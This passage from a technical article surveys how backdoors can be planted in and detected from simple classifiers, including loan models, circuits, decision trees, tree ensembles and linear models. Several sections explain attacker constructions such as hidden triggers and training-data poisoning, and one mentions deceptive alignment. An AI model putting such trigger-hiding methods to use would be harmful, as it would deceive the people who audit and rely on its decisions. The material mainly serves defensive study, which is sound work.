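A coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs, so it measures how closely f follows the parity of the bits in S. If f outputs only +1 and −1, the squares of its coefficients add up to 1, so we can treat each square as a share of the function's total weight. In the example, each of the four terms has a quarter of the weight.

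### No room for a rare exception

A polynomial of degree at most d that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a 2^-d share of all inputs. The proof is by induction on the number of input bits. With no bits, the polynomial is a nonzero constant, so the claim holds.

Now assume the claim for n − 1 bits, and collect the terms of p that contain the last bit:

p = q + xₙ·r.

Neither q nor r contains xₙ, and r has degree at most d − 1. The polynomial p equals q + r on the half of inputs where xₙ is 1, and q − r on the other half.

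- If neither q + r nor q − r is zero everywhere, each is nonzero on at least 2^-d of its half. So p is nonzero on at least 2^-d of all inputs.
- If one of them is zero everywhere, q equals r or −r, and the other one equals 2r or −2r. It has degree at most d − 1, so it is nonzero on at least 2^-(d−1) of its half, which is 2^-d of all inputs.

No better bound is possible, since the AND of d bits, written with outputs 0 and 1, has degree d and is nonzero on exactly 2^(-d) of all inputs.

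If two yes-or-no models have degree 10, their difference has degree at most 10. Unless the models are identical, they disagree on at least one input in 1,024. A comparison on 5,000 random inputs therefore has at most a (1023/1024)^5000 chance, or about 0.8 percent, of missing every disagreement. 5,000 tests are enough whether the models take 100 input bits or a million.

This comparison requires a clean model, which a bank usually doesn't have. With only labelled applications, the bank can't distinguish a behavior that affects 0.1 percent of inputs from the ordinary mistakes of a classifier that is 95 percent accurate. The bound helps the defender more directly in Christiano and colleagues' game. If the inputs are uniform and the rarity ε is below 2^-d, the attacker has no legal backdoored function, so a defender who accepts everything always wins.

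The bound also applies to single bits. Flipping xₙ changes p by 2r, and r has degree at most d − 1, so in a yes-or-no model of degree 10, any bit that ever matters changes the decision on at least one input in 512. A model's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change its decision, averaged over all inputs. It equals the sum of |S|·f̂(S)² over all sets S of bits, where |S| is the number of bits in S, so it can't exceed the degree. Each bit that matters adds at least 1/512 to the average sensitivity, so at most 10 × 512 = 5,120 bits can matter, as Nisan and Szegedy showed in the 1990s. An auditor can find them by flipping each bit on a few thousand random inputs.

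### Scores, thresholds and unusual inputs

If a model outputs a number, such as the value of a house, the difference between two models must still be nonzero on a 2^-d share of inputs, but it may be too small to notice. Take a secret string s of 100 signs, and let

a(x) = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀)/100.

The degree-10 polynomial a(x)^10 equals 1 at s and its exact opposite, but it is below 0.0001 on more than 99.99 percent of inputs. An attacker could scale it to any amount of money and add it to an honest valuation. For numerical outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of their game that limits the average squared difference to ε and requires a difference of at least 1 at the trigger. The polynomial meets both conditions with ε of about 10^-11.

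Applying a threshold to a low-degree score allows even rarer exceptions. The rule "approve if x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ is above 98" approves only the input with a yes in every position. The score has degree 1 but the decision has degree 100, so the 2^-d bound helps only if the decision itself has low degree.

A polynomial threshold function compares a polynomial with a threshold. Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, proved that for any fixed degree, the average sensitivity of such a function on n variables is at most √n times a power of log n. *The Boolean surface area of polynomial threshold functions* (2026) shows that the average of the square root of the sensitivity grows more slowly than any positive power of n, improving on earlier bounds of about n^(1/4). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists another result on average sensitivity, which OpenAI released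 in October.

Upper bounds on average sensitivity can help a defender who relearns the model. When average sensitivity is low, short products carry most of the weight, so a learner can ignore the long ones. But no such bound can rule out a rare trigger, because a rare trigger hardly affects an average. For example, the rule that approves a single 100-bit input has an average sensitivity of 200/2^100, or about 10^-28.

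Relearning works against polynomial thresholds of any fixed degree, whatever the distribution of inputs. The defender treats every product of up to d bits as a separate feature and fits a linear rule to these features. With 100 bits, there are 166,751 features at degree 3, which is manageable, but about 19 trillion at degree 10.

A theorem from November 2026 suggests a faster defense for scores that stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) settles a question open since 2008. A research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof, and PSI has fully formalized it in Lean. In the version in Blanc, Docter and colleagues' *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), every polynomial with values in that range has an input bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of the ratio of the polynomial's variance to its degree.

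A defender could use this to check a suspicious input. They would fix the most influential bit to its value in that input, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the score barely varies. They would then average the model's score over random inputs that share those bits. A rare spike would hardly affect the average, so a large gap between the average and the score on the suspicious input would expose a random trigger. This avoids listing all products of d bits. But the theorem guarantees only that some bit's influence is at least some power of the variance and degree, so the defender might have to fix more bits than a real application form contains.

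The 2^-d bound also depends on uniform inputs. Suppose one rule approves everyone who ticks "employed" and another approves everyone who names an employer. Both have degree 1, and they disagree on half of all possible forms. If nearly every real applicant does both or neither, the rules will almost never disagree on real applications. Even with independent bits, the bound weakens if yes and no are not equally likely. If each bit is yes with probability 0.1, the bound falls from 2^-d to 0.1^d, which is one in ten billion at degree 10. Testing on uniformly random strings instead of real applications restores the original bound, but two honestly trained models may also disagree on forms that no real person would submit.

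### Constant-depth circuits are nearly low-degree

AC0 circuits, which have constant depth and no counting or majority gates, can have high degree. A single AND gate with 100 inputs has degree 100, and all 2^100 products of its inputs appear in its expansion. But nearly all the weight is on the constant term, with only about 2^-98 on the other terms combined. A model that always outputs false agrees with the gate on every input but one.

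Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, proved that every circuit in this class concentrates its weight on short products. If a circuit has M gates and depth D, the products of more than t bits have a total weight of at most

2M·2^(−t^(1/D)/20).

Their proof fixes most of the input bits at random. By a lemma of Håstad's, an AND of small ORs then usually simplifies enough to be rewritten as an OR of small ANDs, and vice versa. The rewritten gates merge with the next layer, so the circuit loses a layer. After enough rounds, only a function of low degree remains. A long product would usually keep too many unfixed bits to appear in such a function, so the original circuit can't have had much weight on long products.

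This concentration gives a simple learning algorithm. The learner estimates each coefficient up to some degree k by averaging the label times the parity over random examples, then adds up the estimated terms and outputs the sign of the sum. The necessary k is a power of log n, so the running time is quasi-polynomial. The original constants are far too large for practical use. For 1,000 gates in two layers and an error of 1 percent, the formula gives a k of about 139,000, which excludes no terms for a form with 100 bits. Later proofs improved the bound.

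The theorem allows an exception with a weight of 2^-98, so a model in the class can still have a hidden behavior. An attacker can add one AND gate that recognizes a secret pattern, or a two-layer signature check with a transcript. But the theorem also helps a defender, because the learned approximation omits the exception.

The original algorithm needs uniformly distributed inputs and uncorrupted examples. *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) removes the second requirement. Its learner takes about as long as the original, even if an adversary has replaced some of the examples, both inputs and labels. The learner discards outliers before fitting, and its error depends optimally on the fraction of corrupted examples. A defender could use it against a backdoor common enough to appear in the training sample.

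*Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that inputs be uniformly random. Its algorithm allows correlated bits if each bit depends directly on only a few others and a fast procedure can sample any small part of the input. The fields on a loan form are also correlated, but they may not meet these conditions.

All these algorithms take quasi-polynomial time, and Klivans and colleagues note that this is optimal under cryptographic assumptions. Learning is therefore slightly too slow to be an efficient defense for the whole class.

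### A trigger made of short clauses

If a single AND gate recognizes the trigger pattern, anyone who reads the circuit can see the trigger. A depth-two circuit can hide it by using an AND of many short clauses. Each clause is an OR of a few bits or negated bits, such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₉". A clause on three bits excludes one of their eight possible patterns.

Suppose an attacker picks a secret string s of 200 bits and draws 1,200 random three-bit clauses that s satisfies. The model behaves normally unless an input satisfies every clause. A random input violates about 150 clauses, and fewer than one input in 10^50 satisfies them all.

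An auditor who reads the clauses has to find an input that satisfies them all. *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011) notes that this was the first problem proved NP-hard, but clauses planted this way can be much easier to solve than the worst case. In a random clause that s satisfies, each bit's value in s makes its part of the clause true 4/7 of the time. If the auditor counts how often each bit appears with and without a "not", and sets the bit to make the more common form true, they will get more than 70 percent of s right. A good solver could probably find the rest.

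A careful attacker would instead use clauses that describe the computation of a one-way function, so that satisfying them means inverting it, as in the one-hidden-layer networks built from 3-SAT formulas. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c takes three clauses:

- a or not c
- b or not c
- c or not a or not b

Further clauses fix the output to the function's value at a secret seed. The trigger is the complete record of every wire's value.

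The game requires a random trigger x*, and such a record isn't a random string. The attacker can therefore alter the clauses to fit x*. For each bit where x* differs from the record, the attacker swaps that bit and its negation in every clause. The new clauses hold at x* and are exactly as hard to satisfy as the old ones.

In satisfiability research, a "backdoor" is instead a small set of variables that makes a formula easy to solve once they are set. The seed's bits are such a set here, because they determine the value of every wire. The seed must therefore be long enough, perhaps 128 bits, that no one can try every possible value.

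The defender can defeat this trigger by relearning the model, without finding an input that satisfies the clauses. Suppose the clean model approves an application when x₃ and x₇ are both yes, and the backdoored one also approves when all the clauses hold. The defender draws a few thousand random inputs and labels them with the suspect model. Almost certainly none satisfies every clause, so all the labels match the clean model's. The clean rule has degree 2, so the learner recovers it quickly. When x* arrives with x₃ set to no, the suspect model approves it but the relearned rule rejects it, so the defender holds the application.

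The clean function in Thomas Read's formula also depends on only two bits, so the same method catches the trigger even though no single gate receives anything unusual. The method takes longer when the clean model is a complicated circuit, and again it guarantees nothing if the attacker chooses the trigger.

### Removing the behavior without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues restrict the true labels instead of the model. The model can be any program that is accurate on average, as long as the correct answers are close to a simple function. The attacker may choose the input, so the method covers a tax model with a list of favored people, which the game with random triggers does not. But their constructions require inputs that are uniform over a known domain.

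A defense is defined as secure if its result is nearly the same whichever accurate model it starts from, so nothing an attacker chose can survive in the result.

| Correct answers lie close to | What the defender does | How accurate the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| A function of bits whose nonzero coefficients are all at least τ in size | Uses the model to find the large coefficients, then estimates them again from correctly labelled examples | Average squared error of about τ² or less |
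| A linear function of n numbers | Extends a line through two random points to the input in question | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs, for a final error of δ |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Fits a curve through d + 1 random points on a line through the input | Within δ/(nd²)^d on most inputs, up to a constant factor raised to the power d |

For functions of bits, the defender uses the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which sorts all 2^n products into groups according to which of the first few bits they contain, estimates each group's weight by querying the model, and discards the light groups. The total weight is limited, so only a manageable number of groups can remain after each round. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products, however its maker tampered with it. The defender then estimates the coefficients from trustworthy examples, without using the model.

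The defense can take much less computation than training a new model. If a yes-or-no function of n bits has degree log₂ n, each of its nonzero coefficients is at least 2/n in size, and the defense runs in polynomial time. The best method known for learning such a function from random examples alone takes about n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. With 1,024 bits and degree 10, a learner without the model would have to consider more than 10^23 products of ten bits. But the defense requires the model's error rate to be on the order of 1/n², which is roughly one in a million in this example.

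For linear functions, the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. The method that corrects a faulty adding program fails here because subtracting a random point from the input may give a point outside the domain. In the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the defender instead chooses two points on a line with the input, each uniformly distributed over the domain. The model is probably accurate at both, so the line through its two answers predicts the answer at the input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. Averaging over noise, by contrast, queries only points near the input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighborhood without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

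The drawback is that small errors grow. In a 100-dimensional ball, only one part in 2^100 of the volume lies within half the radius of the center. If the input is at the center, both random points will almost certainly lie near the edge, close to each other and far from the input. A slight error at either point then causes a much larger error where the line reaches the input. To predict a house price to within $1,000 from 100 features, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs. The attacker can still choose the answer within that $1,000 margin.

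A second version of the linear defense assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless. This version uses some labelled examples to measure any systematic bias in the model's answers, then subtracts that bias. The attacker can then no longer push the average prediction for a chosen person up or down. The growth in error also falls, but only from about n to about n^0.9.

For polynomials, the number of queries still doesn't depend on n, but errors grow much faster: with 100 features and degree 3, the factor (nd²)^d is 729 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a factor of at least n raised to a multiple of d is unavoidable in a closely related problem. They also prove that no secure defense of this kind can work for every distribution of inputs. A loan classifier that misclassifies 5 percent of applicants is well outside these guarantees, because its error is too large and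 applicants' details are far from uniformly distributed.

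## Decision trees, decision diagrams and tree ensembles

A decision tree tests one feature of the input at a time. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the decision. A tree that makes at most ten tests on any input has degree at most 10, so it cannot contain a very rare exception. But a tree with few leaves can still have one very long path. A chain of 100 tests has only 101 leaves and can single out one of the 2^100 possible patterns. Small trees can therefore contain extremely rare triggers, but only at the end of long paths, which are easy to see.

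### Checking the depth of one leaf

Christiano and colleagues turn this observation into a defense for their game. In the game, f is the clean model, f* is the backdoored model and x* is the random trigger. The defender runs the suspect tree once on the given input and counts the distinct input bits it reads, which is the depth of the leaf it reaches. If the depth is too high, the defender rejects the input.

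Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. An input reaches a particular leaf this deep with probability at most 2^-30, because at least 30 bits must have the right values. With at most 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches any such leaf and causes a false alarm is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million.

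Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and a leaf at depth b in f*. Any input that matches x* on the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. The two paths test at most a + b bits, so the trees disagree on at least 2^-(a+b) of all inputs. If the rules allow disagreement on at most 2^-60 of inputs, a + b must be at least 60. The attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random, so a is below 30 except about once in a million times. Then b is above 30, and the defender rejects.

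For trees with s leaves and a failure rate of at most δ, the defender rejects when 2^-depth is at most δ/s, and the guarantee covers backdoors that affect less than a fraction δ²/s² of inputs. With 1,000 leaves and a failure rate of 1 percent, the defender rejects at depth 17 or more and catches backdoors that affect fewer than one input in ten billion.

The check takes about as long as classifying the input and uses no labelled examples. Relearning the tree takes far longer. A polynomial-time learner exists if the defender can choose the inputs, but Christiano and colleagues know of none that works from uniformly random examples alone. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites learners for uniform inputs whose running time is n raised to a multiple of log(s/error). With n = 100 input bits, s = 1,000 leaves and an error of 1 percent,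 that is about 10^33 steps even if the multiple is 1.

Christiano and colleagues call the defense mechanistic because it examines how the tree reaches its answer without running it on any other input. They hope mechanistic defenses, few of which exist so far, will also work against deceptive alignment by looking for a part of the model that is active on the trigger and inactive on most inputs.

An auditor of a single tree can list every leaf at depth 30 or more in one pass through the file, without waiting for a trigger. The auditor can also cut off every path at depth 30, which changes at most about one decision in a million and prevents the tree from containing a rarer exception.

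### When the inputs are not uniform

For other input distributions, the defender can measure the share of ordinary inputs that reaches a leaf instead of counting questions. False alarms stay rare, because s leaves that each receive at most δ/s of these inputs together receive at most δ of them. The rest of the argument can fail when the bits are correlated, but it still works when they are independent, because the share of inputs that reach both leaves is then at least the product of the two shares.

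A hypothetical loan form has 1,000 boxes, one for each region where an applicant might do business. Half the applicants are companies that tick every box, and the other half are individuals who tick one box each, spread evenly over the regions. The clean tree approves individuals and refuses companies. To plant a backdoor for a random individual, the attacker adds a question about that person's box at the top of the tree and refuses everyone who ticked it. Companies are still refused, so the two trees disagree on only one application in 2,000. But the new leaf is at depth one and half of all applications reach it, so neither its depth nor the share of applications reaching it looks suspicious.

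A bank could test whether the distribution of its applications is close enough to uniform. A complete test would need about 2^50 samples for 100 bits. Bun and colleagues study an easier test, which checks only whether a tree of limited size could detect the difference and needs only a polynomial number of samples. However, the depth check depends on regions that contain about one input in ten billion. The sample size in their general bound grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so measuring such small shares would take at least 10^20 applications.

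### Comparing two trees leaf by leaf

If the bank has a tree it trusts, it can find every difference between that tree and a suspect one, whatever the distribution of inputs. It pairs each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other and keeps the pairs whose decisions differ and whose conditions can both hold for the same input.

Suppose the trusted tree rejects only applicants who earn less than $40,000 and request more than $20,000. Its three leaves cover higher incomes, lower incomes with small requests, and lower incomes with large requests. The suspect tree splits on the requested amount first and has six leaves.

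| Leaf of the suspect tree | Decision | Overlap with a trusted leaf that decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $20,000 | Approve | None |
| $20,000.01 to $25,013.71, lower income | Refuse | None |
| $20,000.01 to $25,013.71, higher income | Approve | None |
| Exactly $25,013.72 | Approve | Lower income, more than $20,000 |
| Over $25,013.72, lower income | Refuse | None |
| Over $25,013.72, higher income | Approve | None |

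Of the 18 pairs, eight have different decisions, and seven of those have contradictory conditions. The remaining pair describes the trigger completely, as an income below $40,000 and a request for exactly $25,013.72. The trigger's leaf is only three questions deep, so counting the questions on each path would miss it. Questions about a numerical threshold can isolate a tiny range much faster than questions about independent bits.

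Two decision trees with 1,000 leaves each have a million pairs of leaves, which a computer can check almost instantly. The regions where paired leaves give different outputs don't overlap, so their shares of the inputs add up to the exact rate of disagreement. A trusted tree to compare against is hard to get, however. Two honestly trained trees may differ in thousands of places, and someone would have to decide which differences matter.

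### Decision diagrams

In a decision diagram, different paths may lead to the same question, so a diagram can be much smaller than a tree. A tree that computes the parity of 100 bits needs 2^100 leaves, but a diagram needs only 199 questions, because it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Every input passes through 100 questions, so the depth check is useless here.

Exact comparison still works if both diagrams test the bits in the same order. The auditor starts at the first test in each diagram and follows both at once, using the same bit values in each. Whenever two routes lead to the same pair of positions, the auditor merges them, so diagrams with 1,000 positions each produce at most a million pairs. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this operation that can also add diagrams with numerical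 outputs.

Counting the differences takes one more pass, from the bottom up. A final pair gets the value 1 if its decisions differ and 0 if they agree, and every other pair gets the average of the values of the two pairs that follow it. The value at the top is the exact share of inputs, all weighted equally, on which the diagrams disagree, even if they disagree on only one input out of 2^100. Following nonzero values down from the top leads to an input where they differ.

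### Which questions are easy for which models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares model classes by how hard it is to answer questions about individual decisions. The paper's decision diagrams, which include decision trees as a special case, can test bits in different orders on different paths but never test the same bit twice on one path.

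| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k bits flip this decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular bits guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does some set of at most k bits guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
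| How many ways of filling in the missing bits lead to approval? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, and theorists believe its complete problems are harder than any problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

To find the smallest change that flips a decision, an auditor again works up from the leaves of the diagram, counting the bits that must change. Leaves with the opposite decision start at zero, and all other leaves are ruled out. At each question, following the input's own answer adds nothing to the count, following the other answer adds one, and the auditor keeps the smaller total. The route from the top with the lowest total gives the smallest change. Diagrams also make it easy to check whether particular bits guarantee a decision, which is how an auditor would confirm a suspected trigger.

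*Even-if Explanations* (2024) reverses the first question and studies how many bits one can change without changing the decision. This problem is also easier for decision diagrams and linear classifiers than for neural networks.

But finding the shortest set of bits that explains a decision can be hard even for a single tree. Neither diagrams nor linear classifiers are easier on every question, so the ranking depends on which questions an auditor needs to ask. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present their measure as a definitive account of interpretability. The measure also covers only the worst models in each class.

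### Adding trees together

Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees, usually to improve accuracy. A boosted model sums one number from each tree and compares the total with a threshold. A person can read each tree individually, but the decision depends on the combination of leaves the input reaches across all the trees.

A few trees cause little trouble, because attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first gives a single tree that records both trees' answers. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each become one tree with at most a million, and k trees become one with at most 1,000^k. The defender can apply the depth check to this combined tree without building it, by counting the distinct bits tested across all the trees. But the backdoor's trigger probability must be below δ²/1,000^(2k). For a failure rate of 1 percent, that is 10^-28 with four trees and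 10^-34 with five. The rarest possible trigger on 100-bit inputs, a single pattern, has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31, so with five trees the guarantee covers no backdoor on such inputs.

With many trees, even finding an input that the model approves can be as hard as satisfiability. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove this by turning each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a tree. For the clause "x₁ or not x₄ or x₉" in a formula with 1,000 clauses, the tree works as follows:

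- If x₁ is true, output 1.
- Otherwise, if x₄ is false, output 1.
- Otherwise, if x₉ is true, output 1.
- Otherwise, output −1,000.

If an input satisfies every clause, the total is 1,000, the highest possible. If it violates any clause, the total is at most 999 − 1,000 = −1. A positive total therefore requires a satisfying assignment, although each tree has only four leaves and applies at most three tests to an input.

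This model refuses nearly everyone, but an attacker could hide it inside a useful one. Each of the useful model's trees would first check whether 20 chosen bits match a fixed pattern and output 0 if they do, and each clause tree would output 0 if they don't. The combined model would then give the same output as the useful one on all but about one in a million random inputs. Among the inputs that match the pattern, it would approve only those that satisfy the clauses. If the attacker built the clauses from a one-way function, as in the depth-two circuits, only the attacker would know such an input. An auditor could still read the 20-bit pattern in the file and hold every application that matches it.

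### Planting and extracting a trigger in a forest

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, planted simpler backdoors in random forests. The trees in a random forest vote, so their method edits just over half of them. In each of these trees, it adds tests for whether one feature lies in a narrow range around the trigger's value, and sends matching inputs to a new leaf with the attacker's label. Different trees can check different parts of the trigger. The edits add at most two levels to a tree.

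In a forest of 200 trees that classified handwritten digits, the trigger was a set of particular values for a few pixels. It worked on every test image, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94.3 percent. Standard pruning, which removes branches that don't improve accuracy on clean data, left the trigger fully effective, partly because the questions added to the trees tended to be far from the ends of the branches.

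To extract a trigger, Huang and colleagues first look for inputs that take an unusual combination of paths through the trees. This step alone separated triggered inputs from clean ones very well. A logic solver then searches for a small set of feature values that leads ordinary inputs onto the suspicious paths. For the digit forest, planting a trigger took about half an hour and extracting one took almost nine hours.

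They prove that extraction is NP-complete, whereas planting takes polynomial time, and they conclude that the attacker has the advantage. The experiments support this only weakly. On the four larger datasets, extraction took between 10 and 33 times as long as planting, which is slower but still practical, and the theorem concerns the hardest forests rather than the ones their attack produces. But the extraction method had 50 triggered inputs to work from, and an auditor who has never seen the trigger would have a harder task.

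Searching the file for narrow ranges would not reliably expose a hidden behavior, because honest ensembles contain such ranges too. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define a glitch as a small range of one feature in which the output jumps and then jumps back. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a breast cancer model they trained themselves, the predicted risk dropped sharply and rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

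### How large an ensemble can a verifier handle?

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even if its trees are only four levels deep. Chandra and colleagues still settled most cases within about an hour and a half, for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees with eight levels and hundreds of features. They translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a standard solver.

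Kantchelian and colleagues had used the same approach to find the smallest change that flips a decision. It worked on 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 that distinguished handwritten twos from sixes, and showed that tiny changes could flip their decisions. They then trained a more robust model, also of 1,000 trees but of depth 6, on more than 11 million altered images. After a day, the solver was still searching for the smallest change. The number of trees therefore predicts poorly how hard a model is to check.

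*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. These times grew exponentially with model size, and boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests.

Counting all the examples of a behavior is harder than finding one. Naik and colleagues count the input regions in which changing only certain features, such as race or age, can move the output by more than a set amount. A bank could run the same count for the last digits of a loan amount. Compiling the whole ensemble into one decision diagram proved too cumbersome, so they split the problem into parts and estimate the total within a guaranteed margin of error. They tested ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6.

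Flagging a random trigger when it arrives can be feasible even when finding one isn't. On yes-or-no inputs, a sum of trees of depth d is a polynomial of degree at most d, however many trees it includes, so the relearning defense for polynomial thresholds applies. With 100 bits, the defense needs about 4.1 million features at depth 4 and about 1.3 billion at depth 6. Numerical inputs increase the number of features because each possible threshold counts as a separate bit. With 1,000 thresholds, the defense needs about 167 million features even at depth 3.

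## Linear and sparse linear models

In a tree ensemble, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. In a linear classifier it never does. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and approves the application if the total is positive:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If someone changes the input by δ, the score moves by

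f(x + δ) − f(x) = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

This sum, the dot product of the weights and the change, is the same for every applicant, so a change can have a large effect only if the features it alters have large weights.

### The worst change of a given size

Suppose a bank uses the following model, with invented weights and b = −0.5. Every feature runs from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Value at 1 | Weight | Sample applicant |
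|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $200,000 | 4 | $50,000, or 0.25 |
| Amount requested, whole dollars | $100,000 | −2 | $25,000, or 0.25 |
| Existing debt | $100,000 | −2 | $20,000, or 0.2 |
| Time in current job | 40 years | 1 | 8 years, or 0.2 |
| Cents in the amount requested | 100 cents | 0 | 0 |

The applicant's score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the bank refuses the loan. How much the applicant would have to change depends on how we measure the change.

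If every feature may move by at most ε, the worst change raises each feature with a positive weight and lowers each one with a negative weight by the full ε. The score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 9ε here. Approval requires an ε just above 0.022, or about $4,444 more income, $2,222 less requested, $2,222 less debt and 11 more months in the job.

If the total length of the change is limited to r, the worst change is proportional to the weights. It raises the score by r times the length of the weights, √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. Approval now requires a change of length just above 0.04, which means about $6,400 more income, $1,600 less requested, $1,600 less debt and four more months in the job.

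If at most k features may change, but each can take any value on its scale, we find the largest possible rise in the score by multiplying each weight's absolute value by the distance its feature can move in the direction that raises the score, then adding the k largest results. For this applicant, income can add up to 3.0, time in the job 0.8, the amount 0.5, debt 0.4 and cents nothing. The score can therefore rise by up to 3.0 with one altered feature and 3.8 with two. Changing income alone is enough for approval, since the applicant only has to claim just over $10,000 more.

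The first two formulas are cases of a general rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a linear model's decision cannot change within a distance of |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of the weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm as the largest dot product the weights can have with any change of size 1.

These results are exact, whereas a Lipschitz constant gives only a bound. An auditor who knows only that L = 5 can conclude that, with everything else fixed, the applicant would have to change the requested amount by at least $4,000 to win this approval. The weight of −2 shows that the change would have to be $10,000.

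The weights also show whether one fixed change could get every refused application approved. The lowest possible score is −4.5, so such a change would have to add more than 4.5 to the score. Changing the last four digits of the requested amount moves the score by less than 0.002. The model's maker has no advantage here, because anyone with the file can calculate the same worst changes.

### What sparsity adds

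A sparse linear model gives most features a weight of exactly zero, so no trigger can depend on those features. If a loan model has 1,000 features and only 20 have nonzero weights, a person can check whether each of the 20 should affect the decision, whether its weight has a sensible sign and size, and whether an applicant could fake its value.

If the 20 features are yes-or-no answers, the auditor can also try every combination, which is infeasible for a rule that uses 100 answers.

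The zero weights in a sparse model must be exactly zero. A thousand weights of 0.01 look negligible one at a time, but together they can raise the score by 10 if every feature goes from 0 to 1. Sparsity also doesn't limit how much a single feature can change the score, so the reviewer still has to check the size of each weight.

### Refitting the model

Reading the weights reveals what a change could do, but not whether honest training would have produced them. For many linear models, an auditor with the training data can check that too. Logistic regression, for example, can choose its weights to minimize

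the average of ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + (λ/2)·(w₁² + … + wₙ² + b²),

where y is +1 for applications that deserve approval and −1 for the rest, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This loss is strictly convex, meaning that halfway between any two sets of weights it is lower than the average of its values at the two. Two different sets therefore can't tie for the minimum, because their midpoint would do better. The auditor can refit the model and compare weights, and any difference beyond the solver's rounding error means that the company did not deliver what it promised.

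The auditor can check the delivered weights without a complete refit by computing the gradient of the loss at those weights, which takes one pass through the data. The distance from the delivered weights to the correct ones is at most the gradient's length divided by λ. If λ is 0.01 and the gradient has length 0.00001, the delivered weights are within 0.001 of the correct ones.

The check becomes much weaker if the auditor has to use different data from the same population. With n examples and a light penalty, the standard error of a logistic weight is at least about 2/(s√n), where s is the feature's standard deviation. For 10,000 applications and s = 0.2, that is 0.1, and halving it takes four times as much data. Two honestly trained models fitted to separate samples of this size could easily differ by 0.28 in one weight, so a dishonest company could hide shifts that small from an auditor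 who compares the weights one at a time. Raising all four nonzero weights by 0.28 would add 0.28 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 0.25, to the sample applicant's score, which is more than the 0.2 the applicant needs.

Refitting the model on the original data has a different weakness. If someone has tampered with the examples, the auditor's model will reproduce the backdoor.

### Features that never vary

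Suppose every application in the training and test data asks for a whole number of dollars. The cents feature is then always 0, so its weight doesn't affect accuracy on that data. A dishonest company can set the weight to 7. An applicant who changes a $25,000 request to $25,013.72 then gets an extra 0.72 × 7 = 5.04 points, which is more than enough to guarantee approval even from the lowest possible score.

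Testing on ordinary applications would never reveal the cents weight of 7, but someone who read the model's five weights would notice that cents count for more than income. Refitting the model would also expose it, provided the penalty covers the cents weight. Reducing that weight from 7 to 0 lowers the penalty without changing any training score, so the refitted weight is exactly 0. Without the penalty, any cents weight would fit the training data equally well.

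The unused direction can be a combination of features. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, consider data with d features that occupy only s dimensions. A linear classifier can then have at least d − s separate triggers, each with its own decision, and still make no errors on ordinary data. An attacker can install one by adding mislabelled examples to the training set. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of the total. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

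Manoj and Blum also prove that there is no such room for classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin when the data fill a convex region. Any tilt of the boundary then changes the decision on a wedge of ordinary inputs. But the theorem covers only classifiers that agree with the true one on essentially every ordinary input, and an attacker may be willing to change the decision on one input in a million.

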